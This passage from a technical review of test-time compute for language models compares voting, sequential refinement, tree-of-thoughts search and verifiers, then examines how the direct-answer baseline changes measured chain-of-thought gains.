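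The sequential condition won 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. The largest gap was on AIME 2025 with six chains, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with sequential steps and 30.0% with a parallel vote. Sharma and Chopra recommend sequential refinement as the new default.

The limit of 4,096 tokens makes that conclusion doubtful for reasoning models, because a hard competition problem can take far more thinking than that. In the parallel condition, a chain that reaches the limit gives no answer and the program drops it from the vote, while in the sequential condition the next step continues the unfinished work. The comparison therefore largely measures whether the model has room to finish. The scores for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 fit this explanation. A vote over nine capped chains scored 56.7%, while a single chain in tests by Iwase and colleagues scored 78.9%. The two studies may differ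 in other settings, but a vote over nine chains with room to finish should not do that much worse than one.

The choice of models also matters, because only the two gpt-oss models are reasoning models. The other three, including the Qwen model with the largest gap, are "Instruct" versions without a built-in thinking phase, so asking them to continue may have supplied the long reasoning they otherwise lack. On GPQA-Diamond, which has more questions than AIME, the gpt-oss models did between 0.5 points worse and 4.1 points better with sequential steps.

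Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives gpt-oss-20b 60.0% on AIME 2025 with six sequential steps, but the breakdown by voting rule shows at most 50.0% for the same setting. With the lower figure, the sequential method's lead over the parallel vote shrinks from four questions to one.

Which option works better may also depend on how well a model can criticise its own work. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) reports opposite results for open and commercial models on MathVista, a test of mathematics questions with images. Voting raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 69.7% to 79.6%, while repeated self-criticism lowered it to 67.8%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, voting barely changed the score of 84.8%, while self-criticism raised it to 89.6%. These are older models, so it is worth testing both options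 on a current one.

When accuracy gives no clear reason to choose between voting and sequential steps, speed can. Separate chains can run at the same time, so a vote takes about as long as its slowest chain, while each sequential step has to wait for the one before it.

### Answers that cannot be matched

To count votes, a program must decide when two answers are the same. This is easy for a letter or a whole number, and manageable for a fraction if the program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. But two good essays on the same subject will share almost no sentences, so each gets one vote and the vote is tied. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the method to questions with a fixed set of answers.

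Two correct programs can also look different. A developer can run the sampled programs on the same inputs and group those that produce the same outputs, counting each program as a vote for its group. The programs in the largest group may still share a mistake. If the developer has tests with known results, they can use those to reject wrong programs directly and don't need a vote.

For longer texts, a program can compare meanings instead of exact words. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that finds the group of answers closest to one another in meaning. On GSM8K, drawing more samples raised the method's accuracy from 86.6% to 89.1%. On long answers, where the study marks plain voting as not applicable, the method's truthfulness score stayed near 0.44 regardless of the number of samples. The answer most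 like the others is typical, and there is no reason to expect the typical essay or plan to be the best.

### Parallel chains inside commercial products

Some vendors run several chains inside the product and show the user one answer. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5 pro as using parallel test-time compute, and xAI said Grok 4 Heavy considers several hypotheses at once. Google described Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as producing many ideas in parallel and revising or combining them before it answers. Unlike a vote, combining ideas can produce an answer that no single chain reached.

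The launch announcements for these products did not include the number of chains per question or the rule for picking the answer. OpenAI had been more specific about o1, giving the number of chains and distinguishing a vote from a learned scoring function. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model, more samples or a better way of choosing among them.

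A developer who takes a vote over such a product's answers may pay for the same benefit twice, since the product may already have selected among several chains to produce each answer. A fairer test compares one answer from the parallel mode with a vote over several answers from the vendor's ordinary model, at the same total price and on questions whose answers the developer knows.

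## Searching over partial solutions

Tree of thoughts can drop a bad start early, whereas voting requires finishing every chain. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for problems where an early choice can decide the outcome.

The method uses the model in two roles. As proposer, it lists possible next steps. As evaluator, it judges how promising each resulting partial solution looks. Ordinary code then applies a search rule to decide which ones to continue. In the simplest version, the rule keeps a fixed number *b* of them after each step:

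*S*ₜ = the *b* highest-rated extensions of the partial solutions in *S*ₜ₋₁

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) separates out one more part, the goal test, which checks whether a finished solution is correct. Descriptions of the method often merge it with the evaluator, but the evaluator can only estimate where a partial solution will lead, while a goal test can sometimes establish correctness with certainty.

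### One puzzle, step by step

In the Game of 24, a player uses +, −, × and ÷ to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once. Each step replaces two numbers with one, so a solution takes three steps.

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each partial solution three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best five. The example below uses invented ratings, counts them as 2, 1 and 0, and keeps the best two.

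| Proposed first step | Numbers left | Three ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 |

The program keeps the first two rows and correctly drops the other two, whose numbers can't be combined to make 24. From 4, 4 and 10 the proposer suggests 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. From 6, 9 and 13 it suggests 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6. The last step is 4 × 6 = 24, and a few lines of code can confirm that (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) uses each number once and equals 24.

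A model that writes its three equations without backtracking can't recover from a first step like 4 + 9. In about 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought samples, the first equation was invalid or made it impossible to reach 24.

### A gap of 70 points, or of 25

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. Tree search raised its score to 74% from the usually cited baseline of 4%, but they also measured stronger baselines.

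| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, one answer | 4% | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought, vote of 100 | 9% | – | – |
| Direct answers, best of 100 | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Chain-of-thought, best of 100 | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree, keeping 1 partial solution | 45% | – | – |
| Tree, keeping 5 | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of 100 answers is right. On many tasks, checking this would require the answer key, but code can check the equations here, so anyone could use the method. The tree leads this baseline by 25 points rather than 70.

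Tree search solves 45% of the problems even when it keeps only one partial solution and has no other branch to fall back on. Much of the improvement therefore comes from listing several next steps and rating them before choosing one. Keeping five partial solutions raises the success rate to 74%.

It's unclear whether the tree search and the best-of-100 baseline used the same amount of compute. At the prices implied by the two best-of-100 rows, the tree search's tokens should have cost about $0.38, half the reported cost. If the reported cost is right, the tree search cost over one and a half times as much as the baseline.

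A strong proposer mattered more than a strong evaluator in this game. The tree solved 64% of games with GPT-4 as proposer and GPT-3.5 as evaluator, but 31% with the roles reversed. The tree added little on tasks where GPT-4 already did well. On 100 GSM8K problems, it scored 90%, compared with 86% for chain-of-thought prompting.

An evaluator's mistakes can make the search miss correct solutions, as happened with small crosswords. The program followed the most promising branch and backtracked when the evaluator, GPT-4, judged a remaining clue impossible to fill. GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda", so it could reject a correct grid. When Yao and colleagues turned this pruning off, they found correct solutions to three puzzles that the normal search had missed. But the search did worse overall without pruning, and when they removed backtracking, the share of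 correct words fell from 60% to 20%.

### What now happens inside the chain

Reasoning models already search in a similar way within a single chain, trying steps and backtracking. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed these searches from the reasoning that models wrote while playing a game. Models with larger search trees tended to win more. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from medium to high produced larger trees and more wins.

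The study treats the comparison between effort levels as causal evidence that search improves play. Raising the effort level probably did improve play, but it also gives the model more tokens for judging each position, so the improvement may not have come from searching a larger tree.

An outside program can still do some things that a chain can't do reliably, such as keeping track of where the search has been. In the example, two branches both arrived at 4 and 6. A program that stores the remaining numbers will detect the repeat and explore it once, while a model has to find it in thousands of tokens of its own text.

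Merging similar steps is easy with numbers but risky with prose. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested a search that compares the meanings of reasoning steps. When two look similar, it keeps one and permanently discards the other's unexplored branches. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the search reached an answer to only about 42% of the problems, whether it had 3,000 or 10,000 tokens per problem. On nearly every problem, it ran out of branches before it ran out of tokens.

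A program can also try every possible sequence of steps. Four different numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined in six ways, which gives 36 possible first steps. Each first step leaves 18 possible second steps, and each of those leaves 6 third steps, for 3,888 sequences in all. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second with no language model. Tree of thoughts doesn't guarantee a complete search, because the proposer lists only some of the steps and the search rule never returns to the ones it drops.

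You can trust a claim that a puzzle has no solution only if the search covered every possibility. *StyleBench* (2025) tested five models on making 24 from the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10, using five styles of reasoning with each model. Five of the 25 responses said that no solution existed, and these were counted as correct. But three other responses found a solution, (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 = 24, so the real success rate was 12%, not the reported 32%. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved the puzzle with one style and gave no answer with the tree style.

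The most useful thing a program can add is a verifier that the model's arguments can't influence. If a model wrongly concludes that an equation makes 24, a calculator will reject the equation however confident the reasoning sounds.

### How strict a verifier has to be

Few tasks have a checker as good as a calculator. Tests of a program cover only some inputs, and a model acting as judge can make the same mistakes as the model it judges. If a verifier accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones, and each attempt is right with probability *p*, then

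share of accepted answers that are right = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

With *f* = 5%, 95% of accepted answers are right when the model solves the problem half the time, but only 17% are right when it solves the problem 1% of the time. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers but doesn't change the share that are right. Hard problems, where search is most attractive, therefore need the strictest verifiers.

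A search guided by an imperfect evaluator can lose accuracy as its budget grows. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that this happened on GSM8K and the Game of 24 with an earlier method that used a trained model to rate partial solutions, possibly because a larger search has more chances to find a bad solution that the evaluator overrates. DeepSeek-AI avoided using a neural judge in training because of a similar problem.

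Sharon found that the tree searches in a survey of earlier work generally used real computation only to check steps or finished solutions, or didn't use it at all. They all relied on a model to estimate how far a partial solution was from the goal instead of calculating it, so none could guarantee that it hadn't pruned the best answer.

### A tree on GPT-4o against o1 without one

Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, compared these methods on eleven tasks. They ran tree of thoughts on three Llama 3.1 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but gave o1 and o1-mini only a plain prompt.

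| Task | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | GPT-4o, tree | o1, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 14.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Packing items into bins | 75.0% | 77.0% | 99.0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 47.0% | 41.4% | 90.0% |
| Logical deduction | 91.8% | 32.8% | 74.0% |

The tree greatly helped GPT-4o on the Game of 24, which Yao and colleagues had introduced to demonstrate the method, but o1 did better without it, and o1-mini reached 77%. The tree made GPT-4o worse on two of the other three tasks. On one of them, rearranging stacked blocks, GPT-4o scored 41.5% with a vote among five answers and 12.4% with the tree, while o1 scored 99.2%.

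The tree was also expensive. Solving 100 Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4o cost about $60. The smallest Llama model used 4,500 times as many tokens with the tree as with chain-of-thought prompting, and its score on the game fell from 6% to 1%. Parashar and colleagues suggest that a model this small can't judge which steps lead towards a solution.

These results show that a reasoning model with a plain prompt can beat an older model with a tree, but not whether a tree would help o1, because nobody tested o1 with one. To find out, a researcher could run the tree on o1 and compare it with repeated o1 answers checked by a calculator, using the same number of tokens for both. That baseline could be hard to beat. If o1 had a 73% chance of solving each puzzle, two checked attempts would solve 93% of them. The real figure would be lower because some puzzles are harder than others, but a tree would still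 have little room to improve on it.

### Branching over whole answers

Later search methods often branch over complete answers instead of single steps. In *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a full program, and the search runs it on some tests and scores it by the share it passes. The search then either goes wider, by having the model write a new program, or deeper, by having it improve an earlier one, given that program's test results. The method is called adaptive branching because the scores guide this choice.

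One version of the method keeps two numbers for each option:

*α* = 0.5 + the sum of its scores

*β* = 0.5 + the sum of (1 − score)

Suppose three fresh programs passed 0%, 20% and 40% of the tests, and two revisions passed 60% and 80%. The beta distribution for fresh programs then has *α* = 1.1 and *β* = 2.9, and the one for revisions has *α* = 1.9 and *β* = 1.1. The expected score is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), which is 0.28 for a fresh program and 0.63 for a revision. The search draws a random value from each distribution and takes the option with the higher draw, so it usually revises a program but sometimes writes a fresh one.

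Misaki and colleagues tested the method on competitive programming problems, allowing up to 128 calls per problem with GPT-4o and up to 512 with DeepSeek-V3. The search used only the public tests, and the final score came from hidden tests. At the maximum number of calls, adaptive branching beat both repeated sampling and a standard tree search that always adds five branches at a time. With DeepSeek-V3, the advantage appeared only after 64 calls.

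Neither model is a reasoning model. Repeated sampling also used the public tests to pick its answer, so the adaptive search's advantage can't come from that final selection step. But the adaptive search also showed the model the test results, while repeated sampling did not. The standard tree search is a better control for the branching rule because it also revises earlier answers. An equal number of calls also doesn't mean equal compute, because each revision request includes the earlier program and its results.

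### The same search on a reasoning model

Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind adaptive branching, also tried it on a reasoning model. Its *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a test of OpenAI's o4-mini on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The model wrote its rule as a Python program, and the search scored the program by how many example pairs it got right.

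With 250 calls per task, repeated sampling found a correct program for 23% of the tasks and adaptive branching for 27.5%. The gap appeared after about 50 calls. This is the most direct evidence that an outside search can still help a model that reasons by itself, but it is modest because the difference is only about five tasks. Even if adaptive branching solved every task that repeated sampling did, chance would produce a lead that one-sided one time in 16.

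The result also doesn't separate the effect of the tree from the effect of the feedback, because o4-mini received no information about which examples its programs had failed under repeated sampling. A fairer comparison would provide that information in a single line of revisions, restarted at fixed intervals, with the same 250 calls. If this matched adaptive branching, the feedback would explain the improvement.

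Both scores count a task as solved if any of the 250 programs was right, whereas the benchmark allows only two guesses. When Sakana AI added Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the search found correct programs for over 30% of the tasks, but a simple rule for picking two programs per task scored only 19.2%. A program can fit every example and still fail on the new grid, so the examples are a leaky verifier of the kind described above.

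### An ARC-AGI-2 record without a tree

Land (2026) calls the method in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* a search, although it has no tree of partial solutions. The system collects up to 29 separate attempts from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts work from text, some work from images, and others write code. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read all the attempts together, including the reasoning, and rank their two preferred answers.

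In February 2026 this was the highest verified score on the benchmark, 72.9% at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro alone scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task.

On the public version of the test, which has 167 grids to solve, at least one attempt was right on 144 grids, and the full system solved 128. Land calculates that using judges instead of a vote added seven solved grids, and that letting the judges combine parts of several attempts added one more. A vote over the same attempts would therefore have solved 120, so most of the score came from drawing many varied samples.

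The judges could recognise a correct answer that few attempts had reached. On one task, 12 attempts produced the same wrong grid and 8 produced another, but the judges picked the only correct attempt. On 17 grids, however, they missed a correct answer among the attempts that a strict verifier would have identified.

Land also tried having a model write hints before solving the task, but this narrowed the range of ideas and made results worse. Revision did help in Sakana AI's test, and the difference may be that o4-mini's revisions started from the results of running code, while the hints came only from the model. Land's system kept the attempts in which a model repeatedly ran and repaired its code, at least in the public test.

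Land didn't compare separate attempts with successive revisions at equal cost, because a full run costs about $2,400. Another useful comparison would be to spend the whole budget on GPT-5.2 with text alone, which would show how much of the gain comes from more samples and how much from mixing models and formats.

### Training the model to branch

A developer could also build the branching into the model. *TSLM* (tree-structured language modeling, 2026) is an example of this approach. Such a model would not need an outside program to decide where to branch, but without one, nothing would force it to visit every branch or stop it from accepting its own wrong answer.

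To test whether the tree structure itself helps, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with branching solutions and one with ordinary long chains that include the failed attempts. Both copies would need the same amount of training and the same number of tokens per answer. Otherwise the branching model might do better only because it was trained on more alternatives or used more tokens at test time.

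### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared the original tree of thoughts with repeated sampling on a 2026 flagship model at equal compute. One likely reason is the number of tokens the method needs. If the proposer lists eight steps each time and the program keeps five, a single Game of 24 puzzle takes 11 rounds of proposals and 264 ratings. At 1,000 thinking tokens per round or rating, that is 275,000 tokens. A reasoning model may well solve the same puzzle in one chain with a small fraction of that.

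Recent experiments save tokens by turning reasoning off. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) compared several searches with limits of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens and switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it would have used much of that limit. Mahila and colleagues found that small budgets are a problem even for models that write short steps. With 3,000 tokens per problem, one tree search on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached no answer on 74% of a set of harder mathematics problems.

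Studies also measure compute in different units, such as tokens, calls and dollars. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Lakshmanan, You and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standard way to report it. For a reasoning model, the count should include the thinking tokens it uses to rate branches as well as those it uses to write answers.

A convincing test would compare four methods using the same reasoning model and total token limit: a single long chain, separate attempts with a verifier, revisions that receive the verifier's feedback, and a tree that receives the same feedback. The differences would show how much the extra samples, the feedback and the branching each contribute. A developer can try the methods in the same order, starting with separate attempts and a verifier, then revising with feedback, and adding a tree only if the revisions keep failing to recover from bad starts.

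## What counts as a direct answer when a model reasons anyway

The gain from a prompting method is the score with the method minus the score without it, so the baseline matters as much as the method. For chain-of-thought prompting, the baseline is a direct answer, which researchers have produced in different ways. That is mainly why, as described earlier, the same model gained 68 points on GSM8K in one experiment and 2.3 in another.

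Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons with a direct answer. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. The prompts in those 16 asked for the final answer, showed examples that contained only answers, or gave the question with no instruction. The direct prompt in the IBM comparison by Preet and colleagues also asked only for the answer.

### A requested answer and a forced one

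To find out how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues tested 36 models with any switchable reasoning mode turned off. The main panel had 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. They also tested six larger ones and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship from Alibaba.

Each model answered every question in three ways. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt included "Let's think step by step." In the requested baseline, the prompt instead included a request for the final answer without any working. The forced baseline used the same request, but the program also wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and limited the rest of the reply to 16 tokens.

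A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was given a question about what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. Asked for the answer alone, it still wrote a short chain of thought. The 84-token response explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached the right answer, 3/2. The model's forced answer was wrong and took 12 tokens, while its chain-of-thought answer was right and took 218.

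The main tests were GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Small changes in wording can shift a score, so the researchers ran each condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results. They kept another 24 templates to check their conclusions. Strict scoring required the answer in a box, while content scoring also accepted a correct answer in the wrong format.

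### How often models reason when asked not to

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for most forced answers. A model's *w* is the share of its requested answers that are long, so it can be measured without an answer key.

The average *w* was 43% on both mathematics tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. A long answer may just restate the question without any reasoning. A separate model checked 2,525 of the answers and found a step of reasoning in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. At most 1% of the short answers contained one, so *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons in writing.

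Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 76% of the questions on both mathematics tests, and all 80 of its long answers in the judge's sample contained reasoning. Alibaba billed no reasoning tokens for these requests, so the reasoning mode was off and the model reasoned in its ordinary replies.

The wording of the request strongly affected the result. Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt had no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it prohibited showing any working "under any circumstances". For every model whose *w* changed substantially between four ordinary wordings, requested accuracy rose with *w* while forced accuracy stayed flat. Each comparison is within a single model, so differences in ability between models can't explain this pattern.

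### Correcting a gain for reasoning in the baseline

Let *C* be a model's chain-of-thought accuracy, *F* its forced accuracy and *R* its requested accuracy. Suppose short requested answers are right as often as forced ones, and long requested answers as often as chain-of-thought ones. Then

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *F* + *w* × *C*

Subtracting this from *C* gives the gain over the requested baseline:

*C* − *R* = (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*)

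Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. If a model writes out its reasoning in 80% of requested answers, only 20% of the forced-baseline gain is left to measure.

They ran Qwen4-Max on all 398 MATH-500 problems, using eight of the templates. When asked for a direct answer, the model gave a long one 79% of the time. Written reasoning gained 16.0 points over forced direct answers, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over the requested ones. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9, which includes the prediction. The 2.7 points understate how much written reasoning helps this model, because it had already written out its reasoning in most of the answers that were meant to be direct.

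The following results come from smaller samples of 100 questions per test, using all the templates. HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

| Test | Requested | Forced | Chain-of-thought | *w* | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
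| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ariel and colleagues used a cutoff of 64 tokens for *w* in the HotpotQA row because the answers can be long names.

The assumptions behind the formula hold only roughly. In the panel, long requested answers on MATH-500 were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models got 17.7% right when forced to answer directly and 46.9% right with chain-of-thought prompting. The long answers therefore gained much of the benefit of full reasoning but not all of it. The formula also assumes that the questions a model answers briefly are typical, but models were more likely to write long answers to harder questions. A version without that assumption led to similar choices between models.

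### Which model gains more

The choice of baseline changes comparisons between models because *w* varies so much. Suppose models A and B both score 90% with chain-of-thought prompting. When forced to answer directly, A scores 20% and B scores 40%. A has a *w* of 0.8 and B has a *w* of 0. Over the forced baseline, A gains 70 points and B gains 50. Over the requested baseline, the formula gives gains of 14 points for A and 50 for B, so the order reverses.

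In the panel, this happened to about one pair of models in five. The table also shows how many pairs are still in the wrong order when ranked by corrected gain, taking the order under the requested baseline as correct.

| Test and scoring | Pairs that reverse | Pairs misordered after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict | 83 of 406 | 48 |
| MATH-500, strict | 84 of 406 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 68 of 378 | 70 |
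| BIG-Bench Hard, content | 85 of 378 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, content | 84 of 406 | 88 |

Random variation between prompts can't explain this many reversals. On the three main tests, 92–96% of pairs kept the same order between two random templates with the same baseline. Some reversals matter little in practice because the models' gains are nearly equal, but many involve larger differences. On MATH-500, 314 pairs differed by more than five points under both baselines, and 50 of them still reversed.

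The six larger models showed the same problem, with 9 reversals in 45 comparisons across the three main tests. Larger models did not always reason more often when asked for a direct answer. On GSM8K, *w* was 41% for Llama-3.1-70B and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B, but close to zero for Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters.

Ariel and colleagues also estimated how much a team loses from a reversal when it can use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models. If the team chose models by their gains over the forced baseline but then ran its models with a request for the final answer, each chosen model gained 13.2 points less on MATH-500 than under the best possible choice. Multiplying each gain by 1 − *w* cut this loss to 0.8 points. A sample of 50 questions was enough to estimate *w* on the mathematics tests.

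The choice of baseline matters less to a developer with only one model. Ariel and colleagues used chain-of-thought for a model only if it raised the model's score by more than a fixed number of points. The two baselines led to different decisions for 3–16% of models, depending on the test and the threshold. Most models gained enough under either baseline.

### Findings that depend on the baseline

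One published claim is that chain-of-thought prompting helps larger models more. The panel included eight model series, and the models within each series differed only in size. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced baseline.

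Ariel and colleagues also measured how the gain changed with a model's accuracy in its own baseline. These slopes show the extra points of gain for each extra point of accuracy:

| Test | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.320 | 0.343 |
| MATH-500 | 0.033 | 1.066 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.325 | 0.823 |

On MATH-500, stronger models appear to gain no more than weaker ones when measured against the requested baseline, but much more when measured against the forced baseline. The formula predicts this if stronger models reason more often without being told to. On GSM8K, neither slope is clearly different from zero, but the two slopes are clearly different from each other.

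The direction of this effect is better established than its size. A model's baseline accuracy is also used to calculate its gain, so the two slopes for each test use different measures of ability. When Ariel and colleagues used a separate ability index based on many benchmarks, the slope was still lower under the requested baseline on all three tests, but the difference was smaller and statistically significant only on BIG-Bench Hard.

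The choice of baseline changed whether examples seemed to help or harm. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions with only their answers before the real question. Compared with a prompt without examples, average accuracy fell by 5.67 points under the requested baseline and rose by 2.87 points under the forced one.

The examples contained only answers, and the models followed that pattern. Under the requested baseline, their *w* fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, so they lost most of the reasoning they would otherwise have written. Forced answers leave no room for reasoning with or without examples, and in that condition the examples helped slightly. If a few-shot study reports only accuracy, readers can't tell whether a model has become worse at arithmetic or has stopped writing out its steps.

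With the requested baseline, the examples raised the measured score on BIG-Bench Hard by 21.72 points, mostly because they increased the share of answers in the required box from 56% to 99%. When answers were scored on content, the gain was 1.42 points.

### Where the correction fails

After finishing their other analyses, Ariel and colleagues ran HotpotQA to test whether the findings held. The reversals appeared again, but the correction didn't help. Written reasoning adds little on this test, with a median gain of 0.7 points over the forced baseline, so even a small difference between the baselines can reverse the order of two models.

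Length is also a poor sign of reasoning when the answer is a long name. Only 20% of HotpotQA answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens excluded most of the long names but also missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning.

The correction failed on BIG-Bench Hard under strict scoring for a different reason. Many short requested answers left out the box and were marked wrong, while forced answers started inside it. Much of the gap between the baselines therefore came from format, which *w* doesn't measure. Under content scoring, the correction removed almost half of the reversals.

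### Choosing a baseline for the question

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a product that asks for a short answer should use the product's own request as the baseline, because any reasoning the model already writes is part of what the developer would be replacing. But the result applies only to that wording. On GSM8K, rewording the request reversed the order of 13% of model pairs under the requested baseline and 1% under the forced one.

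The forced baseline is better for measuring how much written reasoning contributes, because it leaves almost no room for any. But starting a model's reply for it can change its answer in other ways. When asked for direct answers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long ones to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, so its requested and forced scores should have been close. With content scoring, it got 36.2% right when asked and 50.7% when forced. A larger Qwen model showed a similar gap on GSM8K. Reasoning in the requested answers would have raised the requested scores, and Ariel and colleagues do not identify what lowered them.

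A team that does not yet know how it will run its models can split a trial between the two baselines. With 100 questions per model, splitting gave a smaller worst-case loss on all four tests than either baseline alone. On GSM8K, that loss was 1.83 points per chosen model, compared with 2.78 for the better single baseline.

### Three measures of an answer without reasoning

A length count is easy to make, but it can't show what the extra text contains. Lei and colleagues examined the text itself with three measures:

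| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Empty-thinking rate | The share of outputs that contain only a readable final answer |
| Question–pre-answer relevance | How close the text before the answer is in meaning to the question, with 0 for no text |
| Explicit inference rate | The share of outputs in which a judge model finds at least one step of inference |

Each measure covers cases the others miss. If a model writes "The correct answer is:" before its choice, the output does not count as empty, but it contains no inference. A model can also state a fact that is highly relevant to the question without drawing any conclusion from it. A single equation counts as inference even if it is only a few tokens long. Five people checked a sample of 600 outputs, and on average they agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time about whether an output contained inference.

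With thinking off, the six models in this study rarely reasoned in yes-or-no answers but nearly always did on open-ended mathematics problems. Those results came from different sets of questions, so to isolate the effect of the answer format, Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of numeric multiple-choice questions and gave each version to Qwen3-32B with thinking off.

| Version of the question | Accuracy | Bare answers | Answers with inference |
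|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proposed answer correct? | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Choose one of these options | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Give the answer | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

How much a model reasons when asked for a direct answer therefore depends on the test's format as well as on the model. Evaluators can't directly compare chain-of-thought gains from a yes-or-no test with those from an open-ended one unless they check how often the direct answers contain reasoning.

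### The accuracy lost when written reasoning stops

Lei and colleagues also used a stricter prompt, "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, it removed most of the visible reasoning and changed average accuracy relatively little. On open-ended mathematics, accuracy fell by an average of about 15 points across the five models whose thinking could be switched off completely.

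That average combines models that followed the instruction with models that did not, and the two groups' results differed clearly. The table shows how often each model gave a bare answer under the strict prompt, and how its accuracy changed from the ordinary prompt with thinking off.

| Model | GSM8K, bare answers | GSM8K, change in points | MATH, bare answers | MATH, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
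| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B almost never gave a bare answer, and their accuracy hardly changed, while GPT-5.4 almost always gave one and lost more than 20 points on both tests. The 15-point average therefore understates the loss for a model that stops writing its reasoning.

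Gemini 3 Flash, whose thinking could only be reduced to a minimal level, gained 11.0 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH under the strict prompt. It never gave a bare answer that met the format rules. About 13% of its outputs in the main conditions lacked a readable boxed answer, so the strict prompt may have improved its formatting rather than its mathematics.

Lei and colleagues then started the reply with "The answer is" and an open box, on the three Qwen models and DeepSeek. Average accuracy on open-ended problems was 83.8% with thinking off and fell to 32.8% with this opening. It fell by 17.8 points on multiple-choice and 9.2 points on yes-or-no questions.

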